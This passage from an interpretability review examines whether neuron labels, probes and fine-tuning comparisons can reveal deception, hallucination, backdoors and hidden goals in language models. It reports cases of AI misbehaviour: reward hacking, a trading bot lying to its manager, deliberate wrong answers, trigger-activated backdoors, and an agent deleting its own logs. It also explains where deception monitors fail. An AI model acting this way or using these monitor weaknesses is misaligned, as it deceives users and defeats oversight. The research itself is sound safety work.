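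The best reply is that a label for what a neuron contributes should be more reliable on unfamiliar text than a label for what activates it, because a strange prompt cannot create new neurons or change a neuron's fixed vector. The "John" neuron described by Shone and Dunlap can push towards "John" or directly away from it, but a jailbreak (a prompt written to break a model's rules) cannot make it push towards "bread" instead. Shone and Dunlap present their work partly as answering the objection that explanations change with the dataset.

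Passages that models wrote from Tigges and colleagues' descriptions activated neurons more strongly than any text in the collection. The descriptions therefore extend beyond the sample, at least to more extreme examples of the same thing. Jailbreaks and gibberish pose a different problem because a neuron may also activate on text that its description does not mention.

Descriptions based only on a neuron's strongest examples may miss such cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily a judge can tell the examples that activate one unit from other examples, though they did not test descriptions. With only the strongest examples, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activations, the neurons' scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores. The study also found several coherent groups of examples within a neuron's broader range, so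 an unusual prompt could activate a neuron because it belongs to a group that the neuron's label leaves out.

The reply therefore answers part of the objection. It puts a limit on what a neuron can contribute on a strange prompt, but it doesn't predict which neurons will activate or what their contributions will add up to. Researchers could test whether the descriptions hold on such prompts by writing them from ordinary text and using them to simulate neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish and new puzzles. Recovery on jailbreaks close to the 73% that Tigges and colleagues measured would largely answer testingthewaters's objection, while a fall to 20% would show that the descriptions depend on the sample of text used to write them.

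### Concepts that no neuron names

Even if every neuron is labeled correctly, the labels may leave out concepts that the model can use. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for neurons that represent 1,500 two-word phrases taken from a collection of web text. For each phrase, they chose the neuron that best distinguished text with the phrase from text without it. These neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen example with the phrase scores higher than one without it. But the text that activated each neuron most almost never contained the phrase. Transcoder features, by contrast, fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time.

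A neuron can be a good clue to a phrase even when its label names something else. For example, an auditor who searched the labels for the phrase "nerve agent" might find nothing, even if the model encodes a lot of information about nerve agents. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models match phrases more often, perhaps because these models have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the neurons matched the phrase 20.1% of the time, so about four in five phrases still had no neuron of their own.

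This limits what one can learn by searching labels. A reviewer who already has examples of a behaviour can instead start with the behaviour and trace which neurons produce it.

### Tracing one behaviour

Arora and colleagues show that such tracing can work. They started with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder examples, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, estimated how much each neuron contributed to that gap, and took the neurons with the largest contributions as the circuit. They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested the circuit on 40 new pairs.

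To test whether a circuit is enough, they set every neuron outside it to its mean activation and calculated

faithfulness = (gap with circuit only − gap with no neurons) / (normal gap − gap with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their means. If the gap is normally 5, falls to 1 with no neurons and is 4.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 90%. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their means, to see how much of the gap survived without them.

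With about 200 neurons, the circuit did nearly as well as possible on both tests. The result on the second test shows that the model depends on these neurons, which we could not conclude just from the finding that about 100 neurons can control agreement. Circuits built from the outputs of whole MLP blocks had to be about 100 times larger. We would expect this from Godfrey and colleagues' argument about rotation, because the model applies a function to each MLP neuron separately but not to each entry in the block's output.

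The results are less encouraging for the connections between neurons, which are also part of a circuit. Starting with 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness on the same simple grammar tasks. A person could read 200 labels in an afternoon but could not get through 100,000 connections in that time.

Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then changed the activations of one group at a time. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example,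 made the model name the capital of another state. They also changed the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 such questions, and in most of them the top answer switched from the capital to the state.

This is strong evidence that some neurons carry recognisable steps of reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. They also chose a separate strength for each group from a range of −4 to 4 times its normal activation. The test would have been more convincing if they had also tried the same range of strengths on groups of randomly chosen influential neurons and found that those groups rarely produced a fitting answer.

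An auditor would not have found this circuit from the labels alone. The "Dallas" group has two neurons, one mainly for Houston and one for various places in Texas. One of the neurons that help the model output "Austin" has a description about words ending in "un". Each label makes sense once we know the question, but a search for "Dallas" or "Austin" would miss these neurons.

### How often small groups explain an answer

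Arora and colleagues started with behaviours they had chosen. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of neurons that work together across 10 million prompts. They linked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were often influential on the same prompts, then tested the resulting groups of up to 128 neurons each on another 10 million prompts.

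One group of six neurons makes the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The six are spread over six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Shilov and colleagues measured changes in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers, except four that are active on a large share of prompts, gave only 0.053. Removing the six as well gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone, which suggests that some of the other neurons push towards wrong answers when the six are missing.

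The neurons seem to produce the behaviour jointly, since removing any one does almost no harm but removing several does a lot. If the 13,271 neurons in Qwen3-8B that we might not understand worked in groups of this size, they would form about 2,200 groups, each large enough to control a behaviour as specific as this one.

Shilov and colleagues counted a group as explaining part of a prediction if removing the group changed the prediction substantially and removing its neighbours instead did not. The group had to pass both tests for at least one layer, while the rest of the model ran normally. By this standard, small groups explained part of the prediction for 10.3% of the new prompts. The figure fell to 8.7% when the explanation had to cover at least four of the model's 32 layers, and to 3.3% when it had to cover at least twelve.

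The other 90% or so of the model's predictions may still be readable. If two groups do the same job, removing either one may change little, so neither passes the test. Other predictions may depend on more than 128 neurons, or on groups that the method failed to find. Still, the two kinds of percentage can be far apart. Researchers at the same company estimate that about 90% of neuron poles in one model have one main job, but in another model they can explain part of the answer through small groups of neurons on 10.3% of prompts.

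The method also depends on the sample of text. About half of the prompts came from educational web pages, and most of the rest from Wikipedia and mathematical text. The method linked two neurons only if they were influential together on at least five of the 10 million prompts. If a secret trigger phrase made certain neurons work together but appeared in fewer than five prompts, the method would not link those neurons on that basis, even if each had a correct label.

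## Whether neurons labelled "deception" reveal deception

A reviewer who searches a model's neuron labels for "deception" will probably find matching neurons, because even an honest model has to represent the concept of lying. Even if the labels are accurate, they don't show that any of these neurons fires when the model itself lies, or that the neurons are inactive when it is honest.

### Four things the label could describe

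A neuron labelled "deception" could respond to text about lying, such as a legal definition of perjury, or when the model recognises that someone else is lying, such as a character in a story. It could also respond when the model itself makes a false statement, or when the model intends to mislead the user, and this last possibility worries safety researchers most. These often occur together. For example, if a model hides a mistake from a user who has asked it to be honest, the prompt mentions honesty, the answer is false and the model may intend to mislead.

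To tell them apart, researchers need prompts in which only one of the four is present:

| Test prompt | Text about lying | Someone else lies | Model says something false | Model means to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model explains what perjury is | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model accurately summarises a car sale in which the seller hides a fault, in a text with no words for lying | No | Yes | No | No |
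| The model names the wrong capital of Australia by mistake | No | No | Yes | No |
| The model sells a car, and tells the buyer only true things chosen to hide a fault | No | No | No | Yes |

Each prompt also needs a near copy without the property being tested. In the car sale that the model summarises, changing one line can make the seller's claims true. In the sale that the model conducts, the buyer can mention having read the mechanic's report, so that the same sentences no longer mislead anyone. A neuron that fires equally on both versions isn't tracking the difference between them.

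A model's false statement can be a mistake or a known falsehood, meaning one the model could identify as false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) consider known falsehoods as an easier target than deception, since a model needs to be able to state them to deceive. But a detector of known falsehoods would also flag a model that invents wrong options for a quiz without deceiving anyone, and it would miss a model selling a car that hides a fault using only true statements. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and running the detector on the replies. This would catch the seller if it denied the fault when asked directly.

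Intent is the hardest of the four to establish, because no single answer reveals it. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door, or it may be acting on what it expects its owner to believe. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what the listener knows and checking whether the misleading answers stop. They have to do this before looking at any neuron, because otherwise they don't know which answers a deception neuron should fire on.

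The usual evidence for a label bears mostly on the first two possibilities, because researchers write labels from text that other people wrote and the model only reads. Tigges and colleagues found that a judge could predict from a description whether a neuron would fire on a passage, which tested how well the description fits such text. A neuron that fires only on passages about lying also fails the standard that testingthewaters proposed, because a reviewer could learn the same thing by reading the prompt.

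### Reverse inference and rare lies

Brain-imaging researchers have long dealt with the same mistake. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, becomes more active when people are afraid, but it also responds to other things, including rewards and unfamiliar faces, so its activity alone does not show that someone is afraid. Inferring a mental process from brain activity is called reverse inference, which the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack analysed in 2006. Its reliability depends on how often the activity occurs without the process and on how common the process was to begin with.

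Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of a model's deceptive answers and 5% of its honest ones, and one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer is deceptive, given that the neuron fired, is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%

In a million answers, the neuron fires on 900 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 honest ones. Treating each firing as a sign of deception would be wrong more than 98% of the time. For half of its firings to be on deceptive answers, the neuron would have to fire on fewer than one in 1,100 honest answers.

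The neuron could still be useful for choosing which answers to examine. An answer that activates it is about 18 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one, and a reviewer who checked only those answers would see 90% of the deceptive ones while reading 5% of the total. The reviewer would need a second method to tell which of those answers are deceptive.

If half of the answers were deceptive, the same neuron would be right about 95% of the time when it flagged one. Some kinds of misbehaviour can be that common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, in 50–96% of runs using three capable open models on three common benchmarks. An alarm with the error rates above would be right nearly every time in that setting, but almost never if the same model seldom misbehaved.

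Goodfire's study also shows that a signal can have several causes. The researchers found a direction in the model's activations by taking the difference between its average activations on sets of simple synthetic code examples. To check what the direction meant, they looked for internet text that activated it strongly. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, and another described a program that hid information in an image to use later.

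These passages are good evidence that the direction relates to cheating in general, not just to a quirk of the code examples. But they describe someone else's cheating, so a monitor that uses the direction might also flag a model that is summarising an article on exam fraud. Goodfire describes the models as "knowing" (its quotation marks) that they are cheating, but a signal that appears both when a model cheats and when it reads about cheating is weaker evidence than that word suggests. The signal can still make a good monitor, and probes built to detect it caught some cases that another model missed when reading the visible reasoning.

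### Choosing neurons to detect and steer

Shone and Dunlap provide the most direct evidence on whether labelled neurons are useful for safety work. Neurons need no extra training, unlike probes, sparse autoencoders and most steering vectors. Shone and Dunlap used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, its automated description and the words its output promotes according to the J-lens.

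These labelled neurons usually fell short of trained classifiers at detecting harmful text but generally beat keyword search, which suggests that their descriptions are informative. Harmful text, such as instructions for making a poison, is recognisable from its content, regardless of who wrote it or why. But the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and misleading in another. The result therefore better supports using labelled neurons to detect content than to detect intent.

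Neurons did better in the steering tests, where Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors to the model's activations and changed its behaviour about as well as trained methods did. If adding a "deception" neuron's vector made a model mislead people more often, that would show that the vector can cause misleading answers, but the neuron might still be inactive when the model misleads someone without steering, since other neurons could produce that behaviour.

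Successful steering also does not establish what a vector means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model on four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model well on one task but steer it on an unrelated third task when added together. Someone who tested the first vector at only one strength would have given it a clear label and missed three of its four effects.

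Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so a neuron from an ordinary model may be much less likely to do so. This is fairly easy to check by adding the neuron's vector at several strengths, including those that occur in normal use, and together with the vectors of other neurons that tend to fire alongside it.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

More researchers have looked for neurons tied to false statements than for neurons tied to deception, because false statements are easier to label. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons that predict hallucination, which is when a model gives a plausible but wrong answer. They sampled several answers to each of many trivia questions and marked them as right or wrong. For the tokens that made up the answer, they measured how much each neuron contributed to its MLP block's output:

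contribution = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the block's whole output vector

They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that drives most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons", those whose activity goes with wrong answers. For comparison, Gao and colleagues trained classifiers on the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy of each, with the random neurons in brackets:

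| Model | Neurons used per 100,000 | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% (61.1%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
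| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

In Llama 3.1 8B, two neurons per 100,000 comes to about nine neurons, which can predict wrong answers to trivia questions with 70% accuracy. The same nine did worse than random neurons on questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. The selected neurons beat random ones in the other 23 of the 24 comparisons, which include a second set of general questions. Gao and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent across all models and settings, despite the one exception. In Mistral-7B, random neurons were already 80.9% accurate on invented things, so much of the signal there must be spread widely through the network.

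To find out what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise (for example, by describing a cat's feathers), followed misleading information in the prompt, gave in when a user wrongly disagreed, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose, though not always steadily. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. The slopes appear to be in percentage points per unit of the factor, so tripling the activations would add only about five or six points.

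Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to want, with wrong answers as one result. If so, the label "hallucination" fits what the neurons predict but is too narrow to describe what they do. A reviewer who relied on it would not expect the neurons to affect how the model responds to harmful requests.

A later study, *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), found that the neurons had almost no effect on hallucination itself. It selected H-neurons separately for several subject areas in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, then scaled their activations by factors from 0 to 3 on 200 new questions per area. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of hallucination in the same area by 0.19 percentage points, or less than one question in 200. Scaling randomly chosen neurons had no measurable effect either. The study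 concludes that H-neurons are markers of hallucination but cannot be used to control it, at least when they make up less than 0.1% of the MLP neurons. Gao and colleagues' results for compliance could still hold, because the two studies measured different behaviours.

Even as markers, the chosen neurons are partly interchangeable. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B with three sets of questions, and 19 of the 22 selected neurons had correlations stronger than 0.7, positive or negative, with other features. Suppose neurons A and B always contribute equally. A weight of 2 on A alone then gives the same predictions and the same penalty as a weight of 1 on each, so the classifier could use either. With real neurons, small differences between training examples can determine which ones are selected. In the study, repeating the selection on resampled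 data produced only moderately similar sets of neurons.

The 22 in a statement like "this model has 22 hallucination neurons" is therefore not a count of anything in the model, because a heavier penalty would have selected fewer neurons and another sample of questions might have selected different ones.

### Neurons tied to safe behaviour

In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons responsible for safe behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests. To test whether neurons caused this behaviour, they used activation patching. They copied the neurons' activations from one run into another and checked whether the behaviour also carried over. Patching uses activations that occurred in an actual run, so it avoids the unfamiliar inputs that setting neurons to zero can create.

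Chen and colleagues also used these neurons to detect unsafe outputs before the model wrote them. This could be very useful for a filter, but it has little to do with honesty, because a model that openly helps someone build a weapon is unsafe without deceiving that person.

A neuron that controls refusal might also respond to something superficial. According to Smith and colleagues, models vary widely in whether they reason carefully about a request before refusing or have learned to refuse in response to a trigger, such as certain words. Patching could identify the same neurons as causes of refusal in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to rewrite the requests to keep either the alarming words or the harmful purpose, but not both.

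### What a truth probe learns

A probe has an advantage over a labelled neuron, since researchers train it on examples of the very property they want to detect. It can nevertheless learn something else that happens to go with that property in the examples. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, showed this with true and false statements. Their probe computes

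*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − *μ*))

where *h* is the residual stream at the last token of the statement, *μ* is its average over the training examples, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training finds the vector *w*, known as the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer and measured its AUC for telling true statements from false ones.

In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" separated true statements from false ones nearly perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But on sentences containing "not", the probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked true statements below false ones. They had probably learned whether the city and country go together, which gives the wrong answer when the sentence contains "not". For example, "Paris is not in Australia" is true even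 though Paris and Australia don't go together. Tests on sentences without "not" would have missed this error. Probes from the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence well.

Probes trained on simple statements also did poorly on harder ones. One task was to judge claims such as "exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on this task had an AUC of 0.82, so the layer contained information about the right answer. A probe trained on the same kind of claim with only two cities scored 0.57 on the five-city task, where guessing would give 0.50. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

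The truth direction even depended on the wording of the instructions. For simple facts, putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without it. The experiments covered models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and used only the last token of each statement. The harder statements were also longer. Some of the failures may therefore have causes other than difficulty.

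These probes classify sentences that the model reads but did not write. Using one as a lie detector also assumes that a model represents its own false answers in the same way. The results also suggest testing whether a neuron labelled "false statement" still works when the sentences contain "not", require counting or follow a different instruction.

### Probes for deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. One of their tests, according to Smith and colleagues, puts the model in the role of a trading bot. The bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its manager asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

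Smith and colleagues argue that tests like this can't show whether a detector works on strategic deception, because nobody can be confident which answers are examples of it. The trading bot has a name and an elaborate persona, so a model that lies to the manager may be playing a deceptive character as instructed, without trying to fool anyone. In a similar test, a model is told it is a secret service agent concealing a breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Gemini was asked who was likely to send prompts like those in that test collection, it very often guessed AI safety researchers or engineers.

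Other examples are ambiguous for different reasons. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake. Another test combines a question about viruses with a statement that the right answer will help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then explained that it had done so on purpose, so it may not have been trying to deceive the user.

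Uncertain labels make the numbers used in a base-rate calculation less reliable. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 answers labelled deceptive, of which 900 are role-play and 100 are attempts to mislead the user. A detector that catches all of the role-play and none of the attempts to mislead has a hit rate of 90%, the figure used earlier. Its hit rate on the attempts to mislead is zero, so the absence of an alarm would be no evidence that the model isn't trying to mislead the user. The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate because ordinary honest answers are plentiful.

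Some of the proposed remedies help more than others. Researchers can label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for the models of 2025, but a detector tested only on such cases may have learned to recognise the written plan, and could fail on a model that doesn't write one. Training a model to lie gives more examples, though the lies may be automatic, like those of a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. Agents that take actions may offer better evidence, because researchers can compare their actions with their statements. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that the file is safe, the report conflicts with what the agent did, not just with something else it wrote.

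Trained probes are clearly worthwhile for properties that people can label reliably. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that asking a model to judge a text was a reasonable baseline, and that probes could do substantially better given enough training data. Where computing power allows, it recommends combining the two by asking the model the question and training the probe on the resulting activations. The probes' advantage depends on reliably labelled examples, which are lacking for deception.

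### Steering backdoored models

One of the strongest results for probes came from models with backdoors. Anthropic trained models to "defect", or follow a harmful hidden goal, when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Its researchers then built a probe from general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, each paired with the answers "yes" and "no". The probe predicted defection with an AUC above 99%, even though it was built without any information about the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

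Smith and colleagues question whether such models are deceiving strategically, since they may be responding automatically to the trigger. The probe could detect this kind of backdoor very well and still fail on a model that plans its deception.

The probe's direction also worked poorly for controlling other models when another team tried it. People share many "abliterated" models online, from which somebody has removed the direction that controls refusal, and an unknown uploader could at the same time add a backdoor that hides harmful behaviour. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. They built a direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post, and steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across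 a whole family of models without breaking them.

A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, which was about predicting defection, not preventing it. A direction can separate two kinds of run because it picks up a consequence of the trigger, and changing a consequence need not affect the cause. The H-neurons, which predicted wrong answers but couldn't be used to reduce them, may be a similar case. A broader comparison, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found that some techniques can flag a model as poisoned but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

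### Counting deception neurons

Finding no neurons labelled "deception" would not show that a model is honest. Smith and colleagues compare deception with a discovered attack in chess, where moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. A chess program may play many discovered attacks without any component that represents them, because it finds each one through a general search of possible moves. Similarly, a language model could give a misleading answer by predicting how the listener will react and choosing whatever serves its goal. The neurons involved might have accurate labels about sales, cars and the listener's beliefs, and none about deception. Smith and colleagues offer the chess program as proof that this is possible, but don't think language models work exactly that way.

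A high count is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains its model on more reports of fraud so that the model can warn people about scams. The model may gain dozens of neurons labelled "deception" without becoming more likely to deceive anyone. The share of neurons with that label is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many neurons the model has.

Many deception neurons firing at once don't necessarily make a lie much more likely either. If three neurons each had the error rates from the earlier example and their errors were independent, all three firing together would raise the chance of deception from 0.1% to about 85%. But if all three respond to text about lying, they fire together whenever the subject comes up, and the chance stays at the 1.8% given by one neuron. The same would be true of forty such neurons. The count of firing neurons can't distinguish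 these cases because it doesn't record why they fire together.

Researchers can use a count to choose which neurons to test first. If a search finds 40 neurons with the label, testing all of them on the four kinds of prompt and their near copies takes little work. The number that fire when the model misleads a buyer, but not when the buyer already knows about the fault, would be much better evidence about deception than the original 40. That evidence would still depend on having answers that researchers can confidently call deceptive, and on the neurons behaving the same way in untested situations.

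## Whether neuron statistics reveal a model's goals

Deception is most dangerous when it serves a further goal. A model that hides its actions so that nobody stops it could do much more harm than one that hides a fault from a single buyer. The most ambitious use of neuron statistics would therefore be to find out what goals a model pursues.

### A pattern in outcomes

Here, a goal is a pattern in what a model brings about across situations. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's computers deletes the log of its own actions. One deletion could be a slip. If the agent deletes the log only when the disk is full, the pattern concerns disk space. But suppose researchers rename the log, move it, or have another program keep a copy, and each time the record still ends up gone. By this definition, the agent has the goal of leaving no record, whether or not any single part of the network represents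 that aim. The definition excludes failures that form no consistent pattern. A February 2026 post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* similarly distinguishes systems that systematically pursue unintended goals from systems that are a "hot mess" of nonsensical actions.

A list of the concepts a model can represent does not determine its goals, because models with the same concepts can act on them differently. For example, two models could have the same two neurons. One fires when the user has made a mistake and adds support for correcting it. The other fires when the user is upset and adds support for agreeing. In model A, the mistake neuron adds 3 points and the upset neuron adds 1. In model B, the mistake neuron adds 1 point and the upset neuron adds 3. Both models correct a calm user who makes a mistake, but whenever an upset user makes one, model A corrects it and model B agrees with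 the user. The neurons have the same labels in both models, because the labels describe when each neuron fires and which response it supports, but not how strongly it supports that response.

Trained models show something similar. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), another version of Chen and colleagues' study of safety neurons, found that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap significantly, but that the two aims require different activation patterns. A list of the neurons important for safety would therefore look much like a list for helpfulness, even though the two aims can conflict.

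### Fine-tuning as a test

Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, allows a direct test because researchers can change what a model does and then look for what changed in its neurons. Shone and Dunlap did this with three kinds of model organisms. Some had backdoors, and others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it started giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. The third kind came from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated text that another model wrote. Someone who read that text might find nothing suspicious, so the trained network is a better place to look for the trait.

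According to Shone and Dunlap, the neuron functions that fine-tuning reuses come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, so they already exist in the base model, before fine-tuning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* supports this with evidence from a different behaviour. Models trained to reason often backtrack, meaning they abandon a line of thought and try another. The study found a direction in the activations of the base model Llama-3.1-8B that reliably causes backtracking when researchers use it to steer a reasoning model built from Llama. The direction therefore existed before the training that made backtracking common.

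Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. If a backdoor changed the labels of 50 of them, the share with any one label would move by at most about 0.01 percentage points. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of poles are not yet understood, a range nearly 200 times as wide as that change. If the training only strengthened the effects of existing neurons, as in the example of the upset user, no label would change and the total would stay the same.

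A neuron-by-neuron comparison can still find those 50 neurons, because it ranks neurons by how much each has changed, however small a share of the network they make up. This works only if the other neurons change less. Harmless fine-tuning also alters neurons, so the sensible control is a second copy of the model, fine-tuned on similar data without the flaw.

### Helping an auditor

Shone and Dunlap tested whether such comparisons help to find hidden behaviours. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, gives the numbers. The audit used 68 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Ten were clean. The other 58 each added something hidden, such as a false belief, a habit of cheating for reward or an assumption about the user's gender. Claude Opus 5.5 acted as the auditor, with no information about the training.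 It audited each of the 58 altered models three times with each set of tools:

| Auditor's tools | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

The auditor that had everything except the neuron readings scored 61%, so that is the fair baseline. Adding the readings raised the score by 14 percentage points, or about 24 of the 174 audits. One adapter made its model bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No audit prompt mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, and a reviewer using ordinary test prompts would almost certainly have missed it. The auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times.

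The 75% was measured only on models with something to find, so it doesn't include a false-alarm rate, which a reviewer would need when most of the models are clean. Claude Opus 5.5 also judged each verdict by comparing it with a description of the training. A lenient judge would probably have raised all three scores, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the scores.

The method also needs an earlier version of the model. People who download an adapter can usually get the model it modifies, but an outside reviewer of a new commercial model may have no earlier version to compare it with. Even with an earlier version, the comparison cannot reveal a harmful tendency that version already had.

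An audit of this kind is a better test of an interpretability tool than the share of components the tool can label, and it also works for tools that don't use neurons. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Agents with these descriptions investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than baseline methods did, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

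### Does fine-tuning keep neurons or replace them?

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion from Shone and Dunlap. It compared two small base models with their "instruct" versions, which were trained further to follow instructions. For each of three tasks (refusing requests, naming capitals and subject–verb agreement), it selected a circuit of 200 neurons in each version. The base and instruct circuits shared 17 to 58 neurons (8.5% to 29%). The study concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces individual neurons.

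The overlap is low but far above chance. In the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B, 82–87% of the selected neurons are in the last three layers, which together have 24,576 neurons. The real lists shared 17 to 39 neurons, while two random lists equally concentrated in those layers would share about one. A fixed cut-off at 200 also exaggerates turnover, since a neuron that slips from 195th to 205th counts as replaced.

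A neuron can also leave the list without changing its function. The upset neuron in the earlier example means the same thing in both models, but it has three times as much influence in model B. The two studies could both be right if training mostly keeps what neurons do and changes which of them a task relies on. That would make it harder to read goals from labels, because the labels would describe the part that stays the same. The studies also looked at different kinds of training, and learning to follow instructions is a much broader change than learning to mention a particular cuisine in 2027.

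How much a model seems to have changed also depends on the measure. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared original and fine-tuned models using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity between the models' raw activations stayed above 0.96, but it fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were passed through a sparse autoencoder.

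A small example shows how the raw figure can hide a large change. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of

(100 − 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 0.98

although the second number has reversed. If the 10 is a component that is always present, and the sign of the second number determines whether the model refuses a request, the behaviour flips while the similarity barely moves. The autoencoder may err in the other direction. It learned its features from the original model, so some of the fall to 0.557 may come from a poorer fit to the new one.

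### Persona features in emergent misalignment

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad or correct advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned. Misalignment also appeared in a reasoning model that saw no examples of bad answers but received higher scores for giving them. Wang and colleagues suggest that such training may draw on something the model already represents, because a score carries too little information to teach a whole character.

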